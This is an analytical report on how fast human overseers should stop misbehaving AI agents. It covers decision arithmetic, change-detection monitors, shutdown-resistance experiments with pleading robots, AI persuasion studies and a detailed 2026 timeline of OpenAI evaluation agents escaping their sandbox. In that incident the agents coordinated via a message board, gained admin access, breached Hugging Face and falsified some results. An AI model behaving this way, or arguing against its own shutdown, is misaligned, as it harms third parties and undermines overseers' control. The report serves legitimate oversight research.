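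Suppose that pausing a safe run causes a loss of 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from a wrong stop, and that a pause prevents all further harm. With a perfect reviewer, pausing is always better than stopping at once. It is also better than letting the agent run during the review if h is above about 0.018 a minute. The range of h in which the overseer should let a suspicious run continue is now a twentieth as wide. Over 100,000 runs, the 999 false alarms now cause the same total loss as 50 wrong stops.

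In practice, a pause doesn't stop all the harm. The agent's job on the second server, for example, would have kept running while the agent itself was frozen. Even if a tenth of the harm gets through, pausing is still the best of the three options when h is between about 0.02 and 3.3 a minute. Above that, the overseer should end everything she can reach and accept the loss.

A pause also lets the reviewer read the logs properly without worrying about what the agent is doing meanwhile. The main danger I see in the arithmetic is that a firm might call something a pause when it isn't one. If resuming takes a week of meetings, or if the agent loses its place, the loss from pausing is closer to 1 than to 0.05.

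### Deciding while the evidence comes in

The analysis so far has assumed that no new evidence arrives between the alert and the end of the review. In practice, a monitor observes an agent's actions one at a time and can wait for more before raising an alarm. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this choice. It assumes that a stream of observations follows one pattern, then switches to another at an unknown moment. An alarm before the switch is a false alarm, and the time between the switch and a later alarm is the delay.

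*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, much like a fixed-limit trip. It ignored earlier measurements, so it could be slow to catch small changes. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time, and Shiryaev later found the best rule for when the chance of a change at each step is known.

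Shiryaev's rule keeps a running probability that the switch has already happened, and raises the alarm when this crosses a threshold. The right threshold minimises

average delay + λ × (probability of a false alarm)

where λ is the number of steps of delay that would be as bad as one false alarm. With one step a minute, λ is simply C/h from the earlier calculation.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in any minute and writes one log entry a minute. Each entry has a 2% chance of being suspicious while the agent is behaving properly and a 40% chance, 20 times as high, once it has gone wrong. If the first entry is suspicious, the probability that the agent has gone wrong rises to 2%. A second suspicious entry raises it to 30%, and a third to 89%. If the second entry is ordinary instead, the probability drops to 1.3%.

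Page's rule, known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), does without the prior chance of a switch. It keeps a score W and updates it with each observation:

new W = max(0, old W + log(likelihood after the switch / likelihood before it))

In the example, a suspicious entry adds 3.0 to the score and an ordinary one subtracts 0.49, but the score never falls below zero. With the alarm set at 8, three suspicious entries within five minutes trigger it, but three spread evenly over an hour do not. Lorden and Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate if both patterns are known.

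*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a simulated series whose average shifts very slightly at observation 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, the CUSUM detection method catches the shift 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would catch it sooner but also causes a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations is about two months if the data are daily, but one second if there are 60 observations a second.

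Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of Shiryaev's rule, with a much larger shift, put numbers on the exchange:

| Probability of a false alarm | Average delay, in observations |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |
| 0.00056% | 27.6 |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms become about 20,000 times rarer, but the delay only quadruples. This is because the delay grows roughly as |log α|/D, where α is the false-alarm rate and D measures how different the two patterns are. In these simulations D is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five observations to the delay. For the slight shift that Xie and colleagues used, D is 0.005 and the same improvement adds about 460. Reducing false alarms therefore adds little delay if a rogue agent behaves very differently from a sound one, but a lot if its break-in looks like routine maintenance.

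Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the point where a model starts making things up as the switch, and measures delay and false alarms in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests two such monitors on recorded runs of tool-using agents. In one set of 48 attacked runs, the better monitor stopped 31 after an average of 2.7 tasks, but the other 17 ended before it raised an alarm. The average delay excludes those 17, so it makes the monitor look faster than it was.

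Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack, but a monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of 6% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that many runs. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous and such a monitor catches 95% of dangerous runs, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

### Seconds before take-off

In aviation, the time available can determine who should make a decision. If an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates down the runway, the pilot must either abort the take-off or continue and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

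The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and start slowing the aircraft (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). The alert may be false. A blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the pilot may hesitate over the cause.

Inagaki's model compares the expected losses from wrong and late decisions after an alert. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, the takeoff decision speed, but the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore rejects both full automation and a rule that always leaves the decision to the pilot.

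An "engine failure" message means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki's model favours showing "Go" or "Abort" directly, which would leave the pilot in charge. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority between pilot and computer did.

The analogy with AI is limited because stopping an aircraft becomes the dangerous choice past V1, whereas stopping most AI agents stays fairly safe throughout. An aircraft on the runway also can't be paused. But the same comparison applies to both, between the time a person needs and the time left before a step that nobody can undo. The engineer could keep the decision while the agent reads files on the second server, with a computer taking over if the agent tries to send them outside the firm.

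A deadline is another way to pass authority from a person to a machine. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes control if the pilot does not respond. A default-to-stop rule similarly shuts down an AI system if no person responds by the deadline.

Suppose that nine times in ten the engineer wakes and reaches the right decision in ten minutes, and that otherwise she sleeps until nine. Without a deadline, the average wait is almost 50 minutes. With p still at 8.7%, a ten-minute deadline is better than waiting indefinitely if h is above about 0.027 a minute, and better than stopping at once if h is below about 0.95. The range is wide because an engineer who hasn't answered after ten minutes is probably asleep, so the rest of the wait is likely to be long.

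Inagaki also gives a reason for caution about handing authority to computers. Faulty hardware, software errors or bad data can make them fail, and operators who know this may feel they have to watch the computer constantly on top of their other work.

### When nobody knows the numbers

All of these calculations use p, which depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same alert means a 0.9% chance of danger, and a half-hour review is worthwhile for any h below 3.5 a minute. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance is 49% and the limit is 0.035 a minute. A firm that doesn't know which of these rates is right can't estimate within a factor of 100 how much harm it should tolerate during a review.

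A firm can estimate how often common failures happen, such as agents overrunning their budget, by counting past cases. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors cannot know in advance how a treatment will affect one patient, so they have to rely on data from groups in trials. There is no such data for a kind of AI incident that has never happened. The monitor's 95% detection rate doesn't help either, because the firm measured it on known dangers. Lynn and colleagues mention that some economists, following Frank Knight, reserve "uncertainty" for cases like this, where the probabilities are unknown.

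Change detection avoids part of the problem. The alarms in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) use CUSUM but are trained only on healthy runs, so they need no examples of failure. They can react to something new, but they detect only that a run is unusual, not that it is dangerous. Healthy behaviour can also change, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a fixed baseline may be inadequate once agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them.

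The value of h is even harder to estimate. Someone who thinks the worst incident would do as much harm as 100 wrong stops should stop at a probability of about 1%, while someone who thinks it would do as much harm as a million should stop at one in a million. No monitor could show that an agent is that safe, so for the second person, following the rule would mean stopping every agent all the time. Past incidents can't show which of them is right. They could more easily agree to a pause that does almost no harm, so a firm worried about unprecedented events would probably do better to make its pauses less disruptive than to refine its estimates of p and h.

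## How well do people judge when to stop a machine?

The half-hour review in the server case is worthwhile only if the reviewer rarely clears a dangerous run. In the worked example, she was assumed to clear one dangerous run in ten. Experiments on people who supervise machines suggest that this rate is too low. Some people have a reason to stop the machine but let it run, while others don't notice the problem and feel sure that nothing is wrong.

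### Robots that ask to stay on

The most direct experiments have people switch off a robot. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with the iCat, a small robot with a moving face. The robot suggested good moves to some players and bad moves to others, and it either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. The instructions warned that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When an experimenter told the player by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, it begged to stay on, and the player had to turn a dial to silence it. The table shows the average time from the order until the dial reached "off".

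| | Polite robot | Pushy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Bad suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Everyone eventually switched the robot off. The analysis covers only 38 players, in groups of 8 or 11, and times varied widely within the groups, so Bartneck and colleagues urge "great care" with the results.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, nearly all students, about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot protested to 43 of them that it was scared and asked them not to. Of these, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the other 42. Those who switched it off took 10.0 seconds on average if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds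 if they hadn't.

In a study by Horstmann and colleagues, people hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, over switching off a businesslike robot that suddenly pleaded to stay on. The researchers had expected the most hesitation over a robot that had joked and talked about itself. They suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the businesslike robot. If so, the result may be relevant to AI agents, which mostly behave like that robot.

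Some of the people who left the robot on felt sorry for it. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of pressing something wrong, or said they had a choice. All of Bartneck's players obeyed an order to switch the robot off, despite its begging. Horstmann's participants could choose, and 30% of those who heard the plea left the robot on. The robots and the pleas also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a plea has less effect on an overseer with a clear duty to stop the machine than on one who merely has permission.

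*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) studied people who had to choose between following a human's instruction and granting a robot's request to stay on. Those who viewed robots positively were more likely to grant the request, according to a summary in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025).

In Oberlender and Erel's experiment, 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to follow their work with interest. When they then pressed its off button, half of them saw all the motors cut out at once, as in an ordinary shutdown, and most of these students described the arm as having died. For the other half, the arm first folded itself up slowly, and most said it had gone to sleep. People can therefore see a shutdown as a death even when the machine has no face and never speaks. The experiment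 did not test whether that impression makes them slower to stop a machine.

Leaving the robot on could do no harm in any of these experiments, so the 30% doesn't estimate how many overseers would leave a dangerous agent running. A few seconds of hesitation also matter little in an incident that lasts half an hour. But each plea was a short script unrelated to the task, whereas an AI agent could give specific reasons to stay on, such as the two days of computing that a shutdown would waste.

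### From pleading to arguing

Some chatbots already make pleas similar to the robot's. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye to chatbots on six companion apps and collected 1,200 replies. They found six kinds of emotional manipulation, including implying that the user would hurt the chatbot by leaving. However, ending a chat is a much smaller step than shutting down a system, and a company that profits from long chats may have a financial reason to allow such replies.

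*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can out-argue people. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

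In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

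None of the participants was deciding whether to shut anything down, so the idea that an AI agent could talk an overseer out of a shutdown is an inference. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI system with the wrong goals might persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

In the server case, the agent knows far more than the engineer about what it has done, and it could give her thirty reasons why the login was legitimate in the time she needs to check one. In the persuasion study, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that matters little when the decision takes minutes. The study may overstate the risk to the engineer, because its participants had no duty to resist and were judging questions of public policy, which no log file could settle. Its AI also had instructions to persuade, which an agent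 running a firm's tests does not. Expertise might protect an overseer, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

An overseer can avoid most of this risk by not discussing the shutdown with the agent. If she pauses it first, it can't argue with her while she reads the logs. If she needs its explanation, the firm could cap the length and speed of its replies. That restriction removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

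Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people know this. Telling them only that they are reading an AI's words may not be enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that such labels reduce persuasion. Fact-checking also has limits. In the experiment on disclosing intent, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims scored above the threshold for accuracy. An agent could similarly argue against a shutdown using only true statements, without mentioning that it had stolen a password.

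### Mistakes that look like success

An overseer first has to notice that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent for six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

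Even so, the participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had found the defect, so a reviewer's confidence is a weak sign that she has found it. The time she takes is a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

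A login with a valid password looks normal until someone asks whether it should have happened, so it is more like a hidden defect than a failed check. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom rarely looked at what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". That user would have little reason to check on an agent that broke into a second server to finish its tests sooner, because the agent would still appear to be working.

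A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second sample was tiny and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after correcting for difficulty.

These programmers were looking for bugs, not deciding whether to shut down a system, but a reviewer with their 61% miss rate would change the earlier calculation considerably. When a wrong stop cost $1,000 and the reviewer cleared 10% of dangerous runs, a half-hour review was worthwhile if the damage was no more than about $120 a minute. If she clears 61% of them, that limit falls to about $30 a minute.

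### Long watches and false alarms

People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar decline among people supervising Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. For the test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

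Testers refused the planted command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 commands through a classifier that can block an action without asking anyone. It blocked 89% of them. The table breaks down the commands.

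| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers were in a test environment, not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting her firm's servers. Because the planted commands were all dangerous, the comparison counts only dangerous commands that got through, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

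In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Someone who read every request closely would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so this figure doesn't prove that people are careless. But it helps explain how a habit of approving develops. In the earlier example, 8.7% of the monitor's alerts were real. An engineer who cleared every alert unread would be right 91% of the time. She would also have a 40% chance of getting through any ten alerts without meeting a real one, so she would get very little warning that her habit was dangerous.

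Many users also turn off permission checks. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used a mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Telling people to be more suspicious would probably not solve the problem. Suppose the testers refused about 3% of harmless requests, as ordinary users do, and suspicion follows the two bell curves used earlier. To catch 95% of the dangerous commands, they would have to refuse about 80% of the harmless ones. The monitor in the earlier example caught 95% while flagging only 1% of safe runs. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different groups of people, but it suggests the testers' main problem was telling dangerous commands from safe ones, not just a reluctance to say no.

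Better automation can make the person overseeing it worse at the job. Dissanayake and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose "Ironies of Automation" describes how people lose practice at a task when a machine takes over its routine parts, yet still have to step in when the machine fails. An engineer who has not managed the servers by hand for a year may have to judge unfamiliar commands quickly when an alert wakes her at night. These alerts may well be harder than the cases she once practised on, because software already handles the easy ones. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* complained that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

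Dissanayake and colleagues also cite research showing that reliable automation encourages complacency, and that automation bias depends on people's trust, their workload and how reliable the system is. If a firm improves its AI monitor, its engineers may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes the monitor still makes. An engineer may let an unsafe run continue because the monitor wrongly reports that it is safe, or end a harmless run because the monitor wrongly reports a break-in.

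### Why people interrupt their agents

Users can supervise an agent by responding to its requests for permission, or by letting it work and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards the second style as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

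Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up early may have differed from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stop the agent at the right moments.

Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Danger is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, as would be expected if dangerous actions are rare. The data therefore show people managing a useful tool and give little indication of how they would handle an emergency. Claude grouped the reasons, which adds some uncertainty.

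People supervise complicated work less closely than simple work. When Anthropic's business customers had Claude take actions, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Agents are also working longer without a break. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, although half of all turns still ended within about 45 seconds.

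### What people add, and what training can fix

The interruption data are also a reason for a firm to want a person involved. Users who supply missing context know something the agent doesn't, and a monitor reading the agent's logs would often not have that knowledge either. In the server case, no program can find a permission that a colleague never wrote down, but the engineer can phone him.

People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. But the difference between the two rates suggests that a firm should ask its overseers fewer, broader questions. An engineer is more likely to think about whether the agent should use the second server at all than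 about the fortieth command it wants to run there.

Skill in the underlying work helps. In the study of hidden defects, advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm that wants an engineer to supervise an agent that manages servers should probably have her keep managing some servers herself, which would also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes.

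Feedback may help as well. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Their confidence barely changed, so they were no better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

Drills would give overseers practice and feedback. A firm could plant harmless imitations of a break-in among the real alerts and tell the engineer afterwards whether she was right. The earlier monitor raised 1,094 alerts, of which 95 were real. If the firm added 200 drills, the share of alerts that call for a stop would rise from 8.7% to 23%, so engineers would be less tempted to clear them unread. The firm would also learn how often its engineers miss a danger, which it needs to know to compare waiting with stopping and cannot learn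 from how confident they are. The main weakness of drills is that they can only imitate dangers that somebody has thought of. Engineers may also respond to real alerts without urgency if they start to assume that every alarming alert is a drill.

Clear criteria mainly help people hesitate less. If the firm's rule is to pause any run that leaves its permitted server, whoever owns it, the engineer doesn't have to phone a manager, and she has no reason to wait if the agent pleads or argues. The rule won't help her notice a danger it doesn't describe. If she follows it mechanically and ends the run without phoning her colleague, she also gives up the knowledge of context that made her useful.

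Better displays can save an operator some reading, for example by showing each login beside the list of servers that the AI agent may use. But they don't solve the problem of speed, and better displays alone were not enough in Inagaki's take-off experiments.

Firms could counter falling vigilance with shorter shifts, for instance by replacing a reviewer after 30 requests. In Anthropic's test, this might have kept the rejection rate from falling from 17% to 5%, but even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it 83% of the time.

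## How quickly did people stop AI agents that went out of bounds in 2026?

The person at the switch in an experiment knows they are responsible for using it, but in a company the first warning may reach someone who can't stop anything or who thinks it is another team's problem. The best-documented real case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing. Responders began the final stop about 54 days after OpenAI employees first saw agents breaking their limits, and less than six hours after the alert that led to it.

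### From the first sighting to the last copy

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events timed to the minute in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so readers can follow some of the decisions hour by hour.

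Around May 26, while the research model behind most of the later attack was still in training, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board for leaving notes to other agents. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

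Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents brought down the internal server that hosted the message board. Responders opened a security incident on July 5, found that agents had obtained administrator access, and took the server offline. They rebuilt it with tighter controls, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, and the intrusion continued until July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 19, responders stopped the ExploitGym runs in response to a new alert. On July 20, the two companies compared their investigations, found the same stolen credentials in both,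 and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By July 23, staff had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. In a public update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the model. The next day, staff shut down another little-used checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from the same family.

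The table assigns each delay to one of the five steps of a shutdown.

| Period | Length | What OpenAI's staff knew | Step where the delay arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 to June 27 | 32 days | One team had seen the message board and the internet access | Noticing, because the news didn't lead anyone to act |
| June 27 to July 5 | 8 days | On-call staff had traced an alert to the evaluation | Authorising |
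| July 5 to July 7 | 2 days | Responders had found the agents' administrator access | Restarting, which came too soon |
| July 7 to July 19 | 12 days | Nobody had noticed the new activity | Noticing |
| July 19, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5.6 hours | Responders had an alert to investigate | Verifying and authorising |
| July 19 to July 29 | 10 days | From July 20, OpenAI knew of the link to Hugging Face | Carrying out |

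By this count, failures to notice or escalate the problem account for 44 of the 54 days before the stop. Another eight days resulted from a judgement by people who had the main facts. People spent at most a few hours weighing the evidence while the agents carried on.

The count is rough because OpenAI dates the first sighting only to "around the same time" as events on May 26, and the 54 days cover many separate runs. Counting days also understates the importance of judgement. The staff made the decisions of June 27 and July 7 quickly, but if they had decided differently, the 12 days that included the break-in might never have begun.

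### Two quick decisions

OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. They had already verified the alert, so it was almost certain that the agents had left their permitted bounds. It was still unclear whether the possible harm justified interrupting a test. ExploitGym may have made that harder to judge because its tasks involve breaking into software, so an attack on the wrong server can look like an overeager attempt at the assignment. The staff may also have assumed that any damage would stay inside the company's research network.

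Even so, stopping the agents would probably have done little harm, because a company can run an evaluation again. A pause of a day or two would have given someone time to ask what the agents were using the message board for.

Stopping this run might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from later runs on a rebuilt server, through a weakness that OpenAI didn't yet know about. Stopping the training runs in late May might have helped more. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvised ways of communicating, and that this likely made a message board a more obvious idea during the tests. If so, the delay caused a kind of harm that the earlier harm-per-minute formula leaves out, because what the model learned in training affected runs that started weeks later.

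The evaluations resumed on July 7, after responders had closed the route the agents had used, removed the exposed credentials and informed the software's maker. These were sensible steps for an ordinary security fault, but repairing a server doesn't stop agents from looking for another way out. OpenAI's table lists three failed attempts, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on July 6.

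According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it nearly six weeks earlier. The rebuild wiped the board from the working server, but OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages could probably still be read.

An outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suggests that the repair held only briefly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research risks from AI. The earliest runs in their data began at about 9 p.m. on July 7, and agents reached the internet about three hours later.

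OpenAI could have restarted with a few agents and had someone read their reasoning for a day. That would have tested whether the old route was closed and whether the agents were still trying to get out.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have" instead. The dates support the stronger wording. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Forlini puts more weight on inadequate monitoring. That explanation fits the days after July 8 better than June 27, when the monitoring worked and people decided not to stop the run.

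### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their test environment.

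OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at the alert, so it is unclear how much of the time was spent waking people up, investigating or deciding. Some investigation was unavoidable because the alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff had to trace it to ExploitGym before they knew what to stop. But the agents didn't read the secrets until 14:43, so freezing the affected systems after half an hour, even without knowing the cause, would probably have prevented it.

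The responders stopped the evaluation before they knew about the link to Hugging Face. Waiting for a full explanation would have taken far too long. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to reconstruct what the agents had done, and they still warn that their account probably contains errors.

The June 27 alert came on a Saturday and the July 5 alert on a Sunday. Three weekend alerts could easily be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a cause. But agents keep working on weekends, so a company that leaves shutdown decisions to people needs someone awake and authorized to make them at any hour.

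Part of the attack may have ended by accident, with no known decision by OpenAI. The biggest single stop came at about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, some 21 hours after the first data left Hugging Face, when many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing their budgets running out together, but they don't know what the process was.

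Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13, two to three days after the first breach. It noticed the intrusion well before OpenAI, which was running the agents and received its first useful alert more than eight days after the breach. But Hugging Face could only protect its own systems, and the agents returned to OpenAI's internal network and continued there until July 19.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

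OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitoring reads an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Before July, OpenAI had similar monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

The part of the claim about noticing is plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 1,200 had joined by July 13. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of the first 50, and its misses were independent, it would still have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. Some called it unethical in their reasoning, and a few refused to take part.

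But the evidence for the claim is weak, because it comes from a retrospective test that OpenAI ran on its own system. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the tested version includes those improvements, the test shows that the monitor can recognise an attack OpenAI had already studied, but it is little evidence that the monitor would recognise the next attack, which may look different.

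OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised. The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to attack software, so even harmless runs would have contained a lot of suspicious reasoning. If 20,000 agents were harmless and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, the security team would have had 200 false alarms to check. A real alert among them might have had no more effect than the alert of June 27.

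The review by Wijk and colleagues can't settle what OpenAI's staff knew at the time of the late-May sighting or the July 19 response, because it covers only June 26 to July 13. For both events, the only source is the company's own account. OpenAI chose the review's dates and could remove any non-public information from the text. The review did not assess the effectiveness of safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

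The review found that in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, though only in small tests. Such falsification could mislead a monitor that looks only at actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The reviewers found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have had good evidence in this case.

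Suppose the page had arrived at 4:38 a.m. on July 10, exactly one day before the first data left Hugging Face. If the responders had been as fast as they were on July 19, they would have begun stopping the runs soon after 10 a.m., with more than 18 hours to spare. If they had responded as they did on June 27, the attack would have gone ahead. OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach, so a later one would have helped only if people had taken it more seriously.

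### September 20: a fast alert and a slow stop

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. On September 20, another Sunday, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. An automatic system should then have ended the run, but it failed. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

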